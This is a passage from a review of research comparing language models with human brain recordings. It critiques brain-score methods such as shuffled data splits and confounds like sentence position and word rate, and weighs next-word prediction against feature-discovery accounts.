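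If these conclusions were right, they would help justify applying human findings to language models, because a shared objective and a brain-like architecture are closer to a shared mechanism than a high score alone. Much of the interest began with the correlation across models, but other evidence is needed to settle whether the brain and the models share next-word prediction as an objective.

### Shuffled and contiguous splits

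An encoding model's score depends heavily on which responses the researchers hold out for testing. Schrimpf and colleagues assigned sentences, words or two-second chunks of story to the test set regardless of what came before or after them. Hadidi and colleagues call this a shuffled split, and it can put the first and third sentences of a passage in the training set and the second in the test set. A contiguous split instead holds out whole passages, sentences or stories.

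A brain recording at one moment resembles the recording a few seconds later, partly for reasons unrelated to the stimulus, such as slow changes in blood flow and attention. If a shuffled split puts the first and third sentences of a passage in the training set and the second in the test set, a regression can therefore do well on the second by predicting something close to the responses to the other two.

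To find out how much this matters, Hadidi and colleagues built a baseline that contains no information about language, the Orthogonal Autocorrelated Sequences Model (OASM). It gives every stimulus a list of numbers with one entry for each stimulus in the dataset. The entry for the stimulus itself is the largest, the entries for its neighbours in the same passage are smaller, and the entries for stimuli outside the passage are zero. In an experiment with 384 sentences, the second sentence of a four-sentence passage might have the values 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 and 0 in the four entries for its passage and zeros in the other 380.

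Suppose a voxel responded strongly to all four sentences of a passage about clarinets. If three of them are in the training set, the regression gives positive weights to that passage's entries, and it predicts a strong response to the fourth sentence because that sentence has nonzero values in the same entries. If all four are in the test set, no training sentence has a nonzero value in any of those entries, so the regression can only predict the average response. OASM's score under contiguous splits is therefore zero by design.

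Under shuffled splits, OASM did about as well as GPT-2 XL or better on all three datasets, and GPT-2 XL never did significantly better. This held for all three ways of extracting GPT-2 XL's activations and for both ordinary and ridge regression. Under contiguous splits, GPT-2 XL's score fell but stayed significantly above zero. The contiguous test was not especially harsh, because each passage belonged to one of 24 topics in its experiment and the training set always included other passages on the same topic.

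### How much of the score a baseline accounts for

To measure how far OASM and GPT-2 XL predict the same part of the brain's response, Hadidi and colleagues fitted one regression to the baseline's features, another to the language model's activations, and a third to both together. In terms of each regression's R² on the held-out responses, the percentage of the language model's explained variance that the baseline also accounts for is

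Ω = (1 − (R²_both − R²_baseline) / R²_model) × 100%

Suppose the language model explains 5.0% of the variance in someone's responses, the baseline explains 4.5%, and the two together explain 5.2%. The language model adds 0.7 percentage points to the baseline, which is 14% of the 5.0 points it explains alone, so Ω is 86%. If the two predicted entirely separate parts of the responses, they would explain 9.5% together and Ω would be 0%.

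The formula needs a safeguard because adding features to a regression can make it do worse on new data. If the joint regression explained only 4.2%, Ω would be 106%, which makes no sense. Hadidi and colleagues therefore use the language model's own score whenever the joint score is lower. Here, they would replace 4.2% with 5.0%, and Ω would be 90%.

Under shuffled splits, OASM accounted for over 80% of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained in the passage data, over 50% in the sentence data and nearly 100% in the story data. Adding GPT-2 XL to OASM significantly improved prediction in around 20% of voxels, 30% of electrodes and none of the story regions. An earlier paper by the same team, *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024), reports that OASM accounted for 81.5% of GPT-2 XL's explained variance in one of the two experiments that make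 up the passage data and 62.7% in the other.

These percentages measure overlap, not what causes the brain's response. Neighbouring sentences usually share a topic, so some of what OASM predicts is probably a response to language, as Hadidi and colleagues point out. But a shuffled split can't separate that part from the rest, and a test of brain-like language processing isn't a good one if a model with no information about words can pass it.

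### Findings that changed with the split

The choice of split can also change which of a model's layers score best. Hadidi and colleagues scored each of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers under shuffled and contiguous splits and correlated the two sets of scores. For the passages, the correlation was between −0.60 and −0.86, depending on how they extracted the activations. The early and late layers did best under shuffled splits, and the middle layers did best under contiguous ones. The pattern also reversed for the stories with two of the three extraction methods, but not for the sentences, where the correlations were between 0.52 and 0.61. Researchers often report only a model's best layer, and a reader might take its position as a sign of whether a brain area deals with individual words or with more abstract meaning. For the passages, that conclusion would depend on the split.

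How researchers extract activations also matters. A language model computes an activation for each token (a word or part of a word), but an fMRI response in the passage data covers a whole sentence, so researchers must combine the sentence's token activations or choose one. Schrimpf and colleagues used the activation for the last token, which in the passages is always the period. Hadidi and colleagues also tried the average and the sum of all the tokens. They compared each unidirectional transformer with each bidirectional one on the passages, using contiguous splits. The unidirectional model did significantly better in 51.1% of the comparisons with the last token, but in fewer than 10% with the average, the sum, or whichever method suited each model best. The last token is probably a poor choice for a bidirectional model because nothing in its training requires the final period to summarize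 the sentence.

Hadidi and colleagues evaluated 45 models, 36 of them from the 2021 study. With contiguous splits and the best extraction method for each model, unidirectional transformers did not consistently beat bidirectional transformers or recurrent networks on any dataset. This undermines the claim that unidirectional transformers are especially brain-like. Contextual models did consistently beat static word embeddings, as the 2021 study had found.

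The correlation between brain scores and next-word prediction depended on this gap between static and contextual models. Static embeddings predict the next word poorly and have low brain scores, while contextual models do better on both, so a line drawn through the two groups slopes upward even if there is no trend within either one. Under contiguous splits, the correlation was significant in every dataset when the static models were included, but in none when Hadidi and colleagues looked only at the 34 contextual models. Under shuffled splits, the correlation among the contextual models was still significant in 6 of 12 cases. Hadidi and colleagues used the same next-word prediction scores that Schrimpf and colleagues had published, so a different measure of prediction cannot explain the change.

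The models' rankings also no longer agreed across datasets. With contiguous splits, the same extraction method for every model and no static embeddings, only one of nine correlations between datasets was significant. Noise could have hidden weak relationships, since two of the datasets have only five participants each. These recordings therefore provide little evidence that better prediction goes with a better match to the brain, but they don't rule it out.

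Hadidi and colleagues also corrected a mistake in the 2021 study, which had sometimes given models sentences from other passages on the same topic as context. Schrimpf and colleagues say in the notes to their code repository, *neural nlp*, that scores with the original and corrected contexts correlate very closely and that the error does not affect their published results. The notes do not cover the choice of split, which is the more serious problem.

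### Position, word rate and single words

Contiguous splits remove the advantage of having neighbouring sentences in the training set, but other simple explanations remain. Hadidi and colleagues tested a second baseline that used only position and word rate. Position includes whether a sentence comes first or third in its passage, where a word falls in its sentence, and how recently a story began. Word rate is the number of words in a sentence or in a two-second chunk of a story. They left word rate out for the isolated sentences, where every response corresponds to one word.

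This baseline of position and word rate predicted brain responses as well as static word embeddings did on the passages, about as well as the contextual models on the sentences, and better than the contextual models on the stories. For the passages, position and word rate combined with GloVe embeddings accounted for over 85% of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained. Position and word rate alone accounted for over 80% of it on the sentences and nearly 100% on the stories. Adding GPT-2 XL to these simple features significantly improved prediction in about 3.4% of voxels, 4.7% of electrodes and none of the story regions. Repeating the analysis with three other language models, including one from Meta's Llama family, gave similar results.

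The figure for the stories is the least informative, because GPT-2 XL explained almost none of the variance in brain responses to them, and dividing by a number close to zero makes Ω unstable. Overfitting may also put large language models at a disadvantage, even with ridge regression. On the passages, GPT-2 XL still did significantly better than the simple features with two of the three extraction methods. Feghhi and colleagues attribute a small part of what remains to the meanings words take on in context and to sentence structure.

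A defender of the 2021 study can also object that position may not be a confound. The original experiment with isolated sentences found that activity at many electrodes rises from word to word as a reader assembles a sentence's meaning. Word position will predict that rise well, and so will a language model that builds up meaning in a similar way. In the passages, position may reflect how the writers organized information, since many passages follow the same plan. Hadidi and colleagues accept that their position features might be predicting brain responses to language, to position itself or to both.

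These datasets can't show which explanation is right, because nearly every linguistic property in them is correlated with something simpler. Position and word rate accounted for about 55% of the variance that GloVe explained in the passages. To isolate grammar, the team averaged GPT-2 XL's activations over 100 sentences with the same structure as each original but different content words. Position and word rate accounted for over 80% of the variance that these grammatical features explained. Separating the explanations would require sentences whose length and position vary independently of their content.

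### Untrained models

Schrimpf and colleagues took the high scores of untrained models as a sign that the transformer architecture itself is somewhat brain-like. Hadidi and colleagues found that position and word rate accounted for more than 98% of the variance that an untrained GPT-2 XL explained in each dataset. Adding the untrained model to these features did not significantly improve prediction at any voxel, electrode or region.

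Feghhi and colleagues explain how a network with random weights can contain information about sentence position and length in the passage data. GPT-2 marks each token's place in the text by adding a list of numbers specific to that place. Before training, these numbers are random, but every token in the same place gets the same ones, so sentences at the same point in different passages end up with similar activations. Information about length arises because each layer contains a function that leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and pushes negative ones toward zero. Random inputs that average zero therefore produce outputs with a positive average, and a longer sentence yields a larger total when researchers add up the activations for all its tokens.

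The score of an untrained model also depends on how its random weights are chosen. In *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language* (2024), Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues tested two untrained versions of GPT-2 on the passages. The version with the standard starting weights from a popular software library scored well above chance. The other, which drew all its weights from the same bell curve, scored about zero. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that the standard starting weights could be loosely comparable to innate brain structure, since engineers chose them to make learning efficient. Feghhi and colleagues instead explain untrained models' scores by information about a sentence's length and position, which has little to do with understanding it. Under either explanation, the architecture alone can't account for a score that disappears when the starting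 weights change.

### A child's worth of text

A common objection to comparing language models with people is that the models read far more than any child hears. Hosseini and colleagues' study mainly aimed to answer this objection. They trained versions of GPT-2 on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They chose 100 million as roughly what a child might hear in ten years, although published estimates range from about 10 million to 110 million. The models trained on 1 million and 10 million words scored significantly below the fully trained GPT-2 on the passages, but the model trained on 100 million did not (p = 0.99). In a second experiment, they followed one model as it trained on a corpus of 9 billion tokens. Its score leveled off after about a tenth of the first pass.

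If this result held up, it would be one of the few in this literature that concern learning, which findings about transfer and interference depend on. However, Hadidi and colleagues list the study among those that used shuffled splits. They argue that its high scores are not evidence that a model is developmentally plausible, because under those splits OASM matches a fully trained GPT-2 XL without reading any text.

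The rise between 1 million and 100 million words needs a separate explanation, since OASM has no training to vary. One possibility is that training makes a model represent sentences from the same passage as more alike, which would raise scores on shuffled splits. Another is that the models acquire more of the information that drives the language network. Repeating the experiment with contiguous splits would help distinguish the two. Even if the second is right, it would show only that a child and a model can acquire similar information from a similar amount of language, not that they learn in the same way.

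### How far the criticism extends

Hadidi and colleagues limit their conclusions to the three datasets. They reviewed 28 language studies that used other recordings and found shuffled splits in only one. They identified eight studies with shuffled splits, mostly on the three datasets, and only one of the eight clearly reported using them. Outside these datasets, they describe the evidence for a link between next-word prediction and brain scores as mixed but leaning positive, particularly in studies that recorded more data while people listened to long, natural stories.

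*Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is one of the stronger studies of this kind. It used ECoG recordings from 160 electrodes in eight epilepsy patients who listened to a 30-minute podcast of about 5,000 words. The researchers divided the podcast into ten contiguous segments, fitted the regression on nine and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until each segment had been the test segment. ECoG is fast enough to follow individual words, so the results depended much less on how the researchers combined tokens.

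Hong and colleagues compared models from four families, ranging from 82 million to 70 billion weights. Larger models predicted the recordings better, although the improvement leveled off at around 7 billion weights and one model with 66 billion did worse. Larger models are often trained on more or different data, which could account for the improvement, so Hong and colleagues looked separately at four GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 20 billion weights, all trained on the same text. The larger models did significantly better than the smallest at about a third of the electrodes.

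Larger models have longer lists of activations, which gives the regression more predictors, so the team compressed every model's activations to 50 numbers. The scores fell substantially, but larger models still did better. The smallest GPT-Neo model also outscored an untrained copy of itself, GloVe embeddings, and a set of conventional speech features, such as the sounds in each word and its part of speech.

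These controls make shuffled splits and static word meanings unlikely explanations for the main result. Position in the story is harder to rule out. An earlier fMRI study found that activity changes over roughly the first 100 seconds of a story regardless of its content, and Hadidi and colleagues saw similar effects in their own story data. The untrained model is a partial check, because it should contain some information about position. But Hong and colleagues compared the models' correlations, and a higher correlation does not show how much variance only the larger model explains. A calculation like Ω, with position and word rate as the baseline, would make the result easier to compare with the reanalysis.

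The larger models in the study also predict the next word better, so the study can't separate the effects of size and prediction on the brain score. Its Llama models had not received the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot, so the results don't directly cover the assistants most people use.

### Models trained on proteins

A different kind of control tests whether the score requires a model trained on human language. Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, ran 243 sentences from the passage data through text-trained transformers and three transformers trained on protein sequences. Proteins are chains of amino acids that biologists write as strings of letters, so a model can learn to fill in missing letters just as BERT fills in missing words. The protein models scored at most 3% of the noise ceiling, while the weakest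 text-trained model scored 23%.

The comparison makes it unlikely that the regression would find a match with just any large transformer. It doesn't show that the match involves much more than individual words, because static word embeddings would probably beat the protein models too. The protein models' vocabulary is designed for amino acids, so their activations may not distinguish English sentences usefully. A more demanding control would be a model trained on English text with the words in random order, which would have the right vocabulary but no grammar. Parra used five 80/20 splits and does not say whether sentences from the same passage stayed together. If they were separated, the text-trained models may have benefited from representing neighbouring sentences as alike, which the protein models presumably can't do.

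Parra also disabled the part of each text-trained model that encodes token position. Scores fell by as much as 0.4, and fell more for unidirectional models. Parra takes this as evidence that the match depends on sentence structure. That may be right, but the scores could also have fallen because position itself predicts brain responses in this dataset, as Hadidi and colleagues found. Removing the position signal also damages almost everything a trained model does, because the model relies on it throughout its computations.

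The study reports that unidirectional models match the brain better than bidirectional ones, but it extracted their activations differently. It averaged the activations for all the tokens in unidirectional models and used the activations for a single special token in bidirectional models. The choice of extraction method can produce such a difference by itself, so the result is weak evidence about which architecture is more like the brain.

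### A checklist of controls

Most of these problems are easy to check for, because the controls use recordings and models that researchers already have. If a result fails one of these controls, researchers can't tell from the score whether it reflects a meaningful similarity or the simpler explanation, though the model and the brain may still have something in common.

| Control | What failing looks like |
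|---|---|
| Hold out whole passages, stories or contiguous segments | The score drops sharply, or the best layers and models change |
| Test a baseline that only represents nearby moments as alike | The baseline matches or beats the language model |
| Test position, sentence length and word rate | The language model adds almost no explained variance to these features |
| Test static word embeddings | Most of the language model's advantage is already present in the meanings of single words |
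| Test untrained models with several kinds of starting weights | The untrained model scores nearly as well as the trained one, or its score depends on the starting weights |
| Combine tokens in several ways | One type of model wins with only one method |
| Compare models within the same class | A correlation between brain scores and some ability disappears without the static embeddings |
| Match the number of features across models | The larger model's advantage disappears when every model supplies equally long lists of numbers |
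| Test a model trained on something other than language | It scores about as well as models trained on text |
| Repeat the analysis on other recordings | The models rank in a different order |

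## Testing whether next-word prediction is the shared mechanism

Next-word prediction is the most specific mechanism that researchers think brains and language models might share. The idea draws on predictive coding, a theory that the brain constantly predicts its input and corrects itself when it is wrong. One argument for it is that models that are better at predicting the next word also have higher brain scores. That correlation did not hold up when Hadidi and colleagues reanalyzed three datasets, but other arguments rely on different recordings.

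The claim can mean that people predict upcoming words while they listen, or that people learn language in the first place by predicting words and adjusting when they are wrong. A language model does both. Training changes its weights θ to reduce

L(θ) = −Σ log P(word t | earlier words; θ)

where the sum runs over the words in the training text. The term for a single word is its surprisal, which is small if the model gave that word a high probability. Most experiments test whether people predict words as they listen, but findings about transfer and interference depend on how people learn.

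### Brain activity before a word begins

Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, first measured how well people can predict words. Volunteers guessed each of the roughly 5,000 words in the transcript of a 30-minute podcast before seeing it, with 50 people guessing each word. They were right 28% of the time on average, while someone who always guessed "the" would have been right 6% of the time. The probability GPT-2 gave each word correlated strongly with the share of people who guessed it (r = 0.79). In one passage, a photographer throws down cookies to entice some animals, and both GPT-2 and the volunteers predicted "monkeys" as the next word. GPT-2 gave it a probability of 0.82, which is a surprisal of −log₂ 0.82 = 0.29 bits, compared with 6.6 bits for a word with a probability of 0.01.

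People who can guess words on request may not do so when they are just listening. To find out, Goldstein and colleagues played the podcast to nine epilepsy patients with ECoG electrodes, without asking them to predict anything. For each electrode, they fitted separate encoding models that used a word's static embedding to predict brain activity at each of 161 moments, from two seconds before the word began to two seconds after. Across 160 electrodes in the left hemisphere, the encoding models did better than chance as early as 800 milliseconds before the word began. They took this as evidence that the brain was already representing the word it expected.

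Two other results also suggested this. When GPT-2 predicted the wrong word, brain activity before the word began matched the predicted word, and later activity matched the word the patients heard. Activity before a word was higher when GPT-2 assigned a higher probability to its top prediction, and activity about 400 milliseconds after the word began was higher when the word's surprisal was higher. Goldstein and colleagues concluded that the brain and language models both predict words, compare their predictions with the actual words, and represent words in context, but they did not claim that the two do these things in the same way.

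### What a word reveals about the words before it

*Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* (Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. A word contains information about the words that came before it. If the current word is "Holmes", the previous one may well have been "Sherlock". A regression can therefore use the embedding of "Holmes" to predict the brain's response to "Sherlock", which starts before the listener hears "Holmes", even if the brain anticipates nothing.

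To test this explanation, the team repeated the analysis with signals that cannot anticipate words. They replaced the brain recordings first with the sound of the speech, measured as overall loudness and energy in eight frequency bands, and then with the static embeddings of the words as they were spoken. In both cases, a word's embedding predicted the signal before the word began. The prediction was also more accurate for words that were easier for GPT-2 to predict, which Goldstein and colleagues had treated as another sign of prediction in the brain. Both effects also appeared when Schönmann and colleagues analyzed the 2022 podcast.

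Goldstein and colleagues had tried to rule out this kind of explanation by dropping pairs of words that occurred together more than once, and by removing from each embedding the information it shared with the previous word's embedding. Schönmann and colleagues applied similar corrections, but the embeddings still predicted the earlier sound. After the second correction, the embedding of "Holmes" no longer resembles the embedding of "Sherlock", but it still identifies the word "Holmes". The regression can therefore still learn that the sound of "Sherlock" tends to come before it.

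The team also analyzed magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings, which track the brain's magnetic fields millisecond by millisecond. When three people each heard ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories, both effects appeared in their brain activity and in the sound. When 27 people heard computer-generated speech, the effect of predictability appeared in neither their brain activity nor the sound. This suggests that the speech itself produced the effect, although the second dataset also had less than a tenth as much data per person.

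The same explanation could also account for the result about wrong guesses. A word that GPT-2 wrongly expects still fits the words before it, so its embedding also contains information about them. The response to surprising words is different because it occurs after the word begins. It shows that the brain is sensitive to how predictable a word is, but a listener who predicts nothing might also need more effort to fit an unexpected word into the sentence.

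Other experiments support the view that people predict words, and Schönmann and colleagues do not dispute it. They suggest a stricter test that requires encoding models to predict brain activity before a word better than the regularities of speech allow. Their MEG data did not pass this test, but less noisy ECoG data might.

### Brain scores during training

Caucheteux and King (2022), in *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, tested the hypothesis by training 36 transformers on the same Wikipedia text, some to predict the next word and some to fill in missing words. They measured each model's brain score at 100 stages of training, using fMRI and MEG recordings of 102 people reading 400 separate Dutch sentences. Models that predicted words more accurately tended to have higher brain scores, with a correlation of 0.77 for MEG and 0.57 for fMRI. Prediction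 accuracy was still the most important factor when the team also considered the amount of training, the number of layers and other properties of the models.

Because all the models were transformers trained on the same text, the correlation can't come from a gap between static and contextual models, as it did in the 2021 study. But as a model gets better at predicting words during training, it also gets better at other things, such as distinguishing nouns from verbs and grouping words with similar meanings, and any of these improvements could raise its brain score.

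Two results also suggest that prediction is not the whole explanation. First, untrained networks had average brain scores of 0.019 for fMRI and 0.018 for MEG, about 40% of the scores for a middle layer of a typical trained transformer (0.048 and 0.041). Second, models trained on next-word prediction matched the fMRI data best when they predicted 32% of words correctly, and the MEG data best at 43%. The most accurate models reached 46% but had significantly lower brain scores.

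Much larger models show a similar plateau. According to *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026), models with 3 billion weights match the brain as well as models with 7 to 14 billion. Larger models usually predict text better, so prediction seems to keep improving after the brain score stops rising. The further improvement may be unrelated to how the brain processes language, or the recordings may be too noisy to show a relationship.

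### Deeper layers and later responses

A model and the brain might also process a word in the same order. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* (Goldstein, Ham and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ECoG recordings of nine patients listening to the same podcast, seven of whom had electrodes in the areas of interest. The researchers fitted encoding models to predict brain activity from each of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers and noted when each layer's predictions were most accurate. In the inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area, deeper layers peaked later (r = 0.85). Correlations were even higher in two areas of the temporal lobe (0.92 and 0.93), but an area near the auditory cortex showed no clear pattern. Results were similar with Llama 2.

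The main analysis used only the 1,709 words that GPT-2 XL had predicted correctly, and one of the temporal areas had only six electrodes. The significance tests treated the 48 layers as separate observations, so they provide little evidence about whether the pattern would hold in other patients. Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2026) have since published an *Author Correction*, which is worth checking before relying on the exact figures.

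If deeper layers do match later brain responses, this suggests that both systems process a word in similar stages, but it doesn't require either of them to predict the next word. A listener who hears "shot" needs time to work out whether it refers to a photograph, a drink or a basketball game, and a transformer also adds context from layer to layer. The match could therefore appear even if the brain only interpreted words as they arrived.

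### The feature-discovery account

Even if a model learns by predicting words, its match with the brain may have a different cause. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, argue that next-word prediction is one of many tasks that lead a network to discover useful features of language. Information about a word's part of speech, the topic of the text, and which person a pronoun refers to helps a model predict the next word. The brain probably needs the same information to understand a sentence, whatever its objective is.

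Antonello and Huth collected 97 sets of activations from language models, translation systems and other language software. They used each set to predict fMRI responses in five people who listened to about five hours of stories. Sets that predicted the next word better also had higher brain scores (r = 0.847), as earlier researchers had found.

To measure how general each set was, they then trained a small linear network to predict it from static word embeddings, with only 20 numbers in the network's middle layer. They tested how well those 20 numbers predicted the other 96 sets. This measure of generality correlated with brain scores (r = 0.864) about as well as next-word prediction did.

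We can't tell from these correlations which quantity is responsible, because all three rise together. To illustrate this, Antonello and Huth also scored each set on how well it predicted the activations of a system that translates English into German. That score correlated with brain scores at 0.780. If a correlation were enough to show that the brain's objective is next-word prediction, this one would suggest that its objective is translating English into German, though none of the listeners spoke fluent German.

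Their other test compared layers within GPT-2. The later layers are better at next-word prediction, but brain scores peaked 60% to 80% of the way through the network and then fell sharply. An average across the brain could hide a small area that represents predictions, so the researchers fitted encoding models to the best layer, the last layer, and both together. In the smaller version of GPT-2, the last of the 12 layers explained no significant variance beyond the ninth layer in any part of the cortex. If a brain area represented predictions in the way GPT-2 does, the last layer should have explained additional variance there.

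A defender of shared prediction could reply that the brain predicts meanings rather than exact words, while GPT-2's last layer specializes in choosing the next word or word fragment. Antonello and Huth find this plausible but want a testable version of the theory. They also acknowledge that fMRI may be too coarse to detect predictions.

The 2025 ECoG study by Goldstein and colleagues suggests that late layers contain information about brain activity that the best middle layer lacks. But they compressed each layer to 50 numbers, which may have discarded information in the middle layer, so their result isn't directly comparable with one based on whole layers.

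*Training language models to summarize narratives improves brain alignment* (2022) adds some support for the feature account, because it attributes part of the match between brains and models to a deeper understanding of the text, independent of how well a model predicts words. Antonello and Huth claim only that encoding models don't currently provide evidence for predictive coding, not that predictive coding is false.

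### What drives the match

Several studies from 2026 examine what makes a model's activations useful for predicting brain activity. In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), 112 people listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French during fMRI. The researchers tested the encoding models on whole sections of the story that they had not used to fit them.

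Yang and colleagues tested whether surprisal or intrinsic dimensionality could explain why middle layers match the brain best. They estimated both at each layer of a multilingual version of BERT. Intrinsic dimensionality is roughly the number of independent ways in which a layer's activations vary. A high value might indicate that a layer represents many abstract features, and *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) links brain scores to this kind of abstraction. Neither measure followed the brain scores across layers. Surprisal fell from layer to layer and dropped sharply at the last one, while intrinsic dimensionality peaked at the tenth of 12 layers.

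BERT isn't trained to predict the next word, which weakens this result as evidence against next-word prediction. The team also gave BERT only the current sentence as context, which may help explain why static embeddings did as well as BERT or better across the whole brain, unlike in Hadidi and colleagues' reanalysis. BERT's last layer did improve on its input layer in 46 of 416 brain areas, so context made some difference.

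Yang and colleagues also found no consistent progression in which deeper layers matched higher-level brain areas. This doesn't contradict the 2025 ECoG study, which compared the timing of responses within each area, something fMRI is too slow to do.

The match also depends on only a small part of a model's activations. In *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, Paris and Finn (2026) analyzed the ECoG podcast data, along with electrode recordings from people watching a movie and fMRI recordings of people listening to stories. They fitted a regression to predict responses at all the recording sites from a layer's activations. They then kept only the few directions in the activations that accounted for most of the predicted responses and fitted a new regression on those. The new regression recovered the full score with only 1–3% as many dimensions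 as the original activations.

For the podcast, Paris and Finn needed an average of 20 directions. When they kept the directions along which the activations varied most, they generally needed hundreds. The directions they found in some people also worked for people they had left out, so the directions weren't just fitting one person's recordings. However, a small number of directions was also enough for an untrained GPT-2, which hasn't learned anything about predicting words.

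GPT-2's uncertainty about the next word was easier to read from the useful directions than from an equal number of the directions with the most variance. This could be a sign that the brain and the model both predict upcoming words. But a word's position in the sentence was also easier to read from the useful directions, and Hadidi and colleagues had identified position as a possible confound. The same was true of the loudness of the speech, although the models had only seen a transcript, so the directions must include information that correlates with loudness. Paris and Finn warn that good predictions of brain activity don't show which of several correlated features is responsible. Paris and Finn also cannot tell whether so few directions are enough because the recordings are noisy or because the models lack some of what the brain represents.

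Other researchers have tried to separate these features with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. These features are often easier to interpret than the individual numbers in the activation. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, found that features related to meaning recovered 94% of the best brain score. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) combines such features with surprisal. In three datasets, surprisal explained responses in frontal areas well, while responses in temporal areas depended more on the content of the text.

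*Back to the Feature* applies the same approach to ECoG recordings. Before the researchers separated the features, the same parts of the activations seemed to matter everywhere. Once they were separated, different features predicted activity in the superior temporal gyrus than in the inferior frontal gyrus, and before a word began than after. These studies suggest that a single brain score combines several kinds of similarity, and that sensitivity to predictable words is probably one of them.

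### Which results distinguish the two accounts

| Result | If the match comes from shared next-word prediction | If the match comes from shared features of language |
|---|---|---|
| Brain scores rise as a model learns to predict words | Expected | Expected |
| A word's embedding predicts brain activity before the word begins | Expected | Expected, because neighbouring words are related |
| Deeper layers match later responses | Possible | Possible |
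| Brain activity rises after surprising words | Expected | Possible, but the account doesn't predict it |
| Brain scores also track how well activations predict a translation system | Possible, but the account doesn't predict it | Expected |
| Middle layers match the brain better than the last layer | Expected only if the brain predicts something other than exact words | Expected |
| The best word predictors do not have the best brain scores | Not expected | Expected if the last gains in accuracy add few useful features |

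The feature account explains the brain scores better, mainly because of the results on layers and the best word predictors. But both accounts could be partly right. People could predict words as they listen while most of the match with language models comes from information about meaning and grammar. Brain activity that predicts the next word better than the preceding speech does would be stronger evidence for shared prediction. A neural circuit that uses prediction as an objective for learning language would also convince Antonello and Huth, but finding one would require much more direct access to the brain's circuits.

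### Why a shared objective would not be enough

Even if children learn language by predicting words, findings about human learning might not apply to language models, because two systems can reduce the same prediction error in different ways. Suppose two learners study a year of financial news, in which "bank" usually precedes "account", and then a year of geography, in which it usually precedes "erosion". One keeps a single list of the words that follow "bank" and rewrites it during the second year. The other keeps a separate list for each subject. Both learn to predict their current reading equally well, but only the first forgets what it learned about finance.

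These learners have the same objective L and training data but show opposite results on interference. The state U(θ, D) a learner reaches therefore depends on more than its objective, and so does transfer from one skill to another.

It also remains uncertain whether children learn by predicting the next word. In 2022, Goldstein and colleagues left this question to future research and suggested that the brain probably uses other objectives too. Their behavioural experiment compared people's guesses directly with GPT-2's, and it supports the conclusion that findings about which words people find predictable are likely to apply to the model. This more modest conclusion doesn't depend on brain recordings. To apply the finding on far transfer to models, researchers would need a similar comparison of how further training affects people and models.

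## Varying training data, objective and architecture one at a time

When a network predicts the brain well, the two may work alike, or they may only have had to make sense of the same kind of input. Comparing existing networks rarely separates these explanations, because networks that differ in task performance usually also differ in size, design and training data. Researchers can instead run controlled experiments, changing the architecture, the objective or the training data while holding the other two fixed, and measure how much the network's prediction of the brain improves or worsens.

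If S(A, L, D) is the brain score of the finished network, the effect of replacing photographs with satellite images is

S(A, L, D_satellite) − S(A, L, D_photographs)

Two networks with the same architecture, objective and training data still differ slightly because training starts from random weights. A difference in brain-similarity scores counts only if it is larger than the differences between such copies. If the score barely changes when only the architecture changes, a high score is not evidence for one architecture over another. If the score falls when only the data change, some of the similarity depends on the training data.

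Changing one factor at a time from a single starting point can miss interactions between factors. Suppose a small network scores 0.20 after training on photographs and 0.19 after training on satellite images, while a large one scores 0.30 and 0.22. Someone who tested only the small network would conclude that the images hardly matter. A fourth factor, the learning rule, determines how a network changes in response to data. It matters most for findings about transfer, but controlled comparisons with the brain usually don't vary it.

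Researchers have taken this design furthest in vision, where the work began with a correlation much like the one between next-word prediction and brain scores.

### Object recognition and the monkey brain

In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) recorded from 168 sites in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of macaques as the monkeys looked at 5,760 images. The images showed animals, cars, faces and other objects in varying positions, sizes and poses, against unrelated backgrounds. The team then generated thousands of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. Each network had 57 adjustable settings, including the number of layers, which ranged from one to three. The filter weights were drawn at random from a range determined by the settings.

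Among 2,016 networks with random settings, those that recognized objects better also tended to predict the IT recordings better (r = 0.55). The correlation rose to 0.78 among 2,043 networks from a search for settings that improved recognition. That search used no brain data, but its best networks predicted the recordings as well as the best networks from a separate search for settings that improved those predictions.

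Yamins and colleagues next used a similar search to build a larger network that matched human performance on their recognition tests. Its top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance at a typical IT site, almost twice as much as the best earlier model did. The layer below predicted 51.7% in V4, an area that supplies much of IT's input. They concluded that pressure to recognize objects had directly shaped the visual cortex.

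Yamins and colleagues also tested whether accurate object recognition was enough to predict responses in inferior temporal cortex (IT). An imaginary observer that knows every image's correct category predicted those responses much less well than the network did. They inferred that the network's predictions depended on both its recognition performance and its layered architecture.

No single setting predicted the IT score nearly as well as recognition performance did. But researchers can't change performance directly, only the settings that produce it. A network that recognizes objects better probably also represents edges, textures and backgrounds better, and any of these could raise its score. All the networks were convolutional, so the study didn't test other kinds of architecture.

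### The backgrounds behind the objects

Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, found that much of a network's score on images of objects against random backgrounds comes from the backgrounds. They used 3,200 such images, covering eight object categories, with recordings from macaque IT. The images are part of Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks networks by how well they predict brain and behavioural data.

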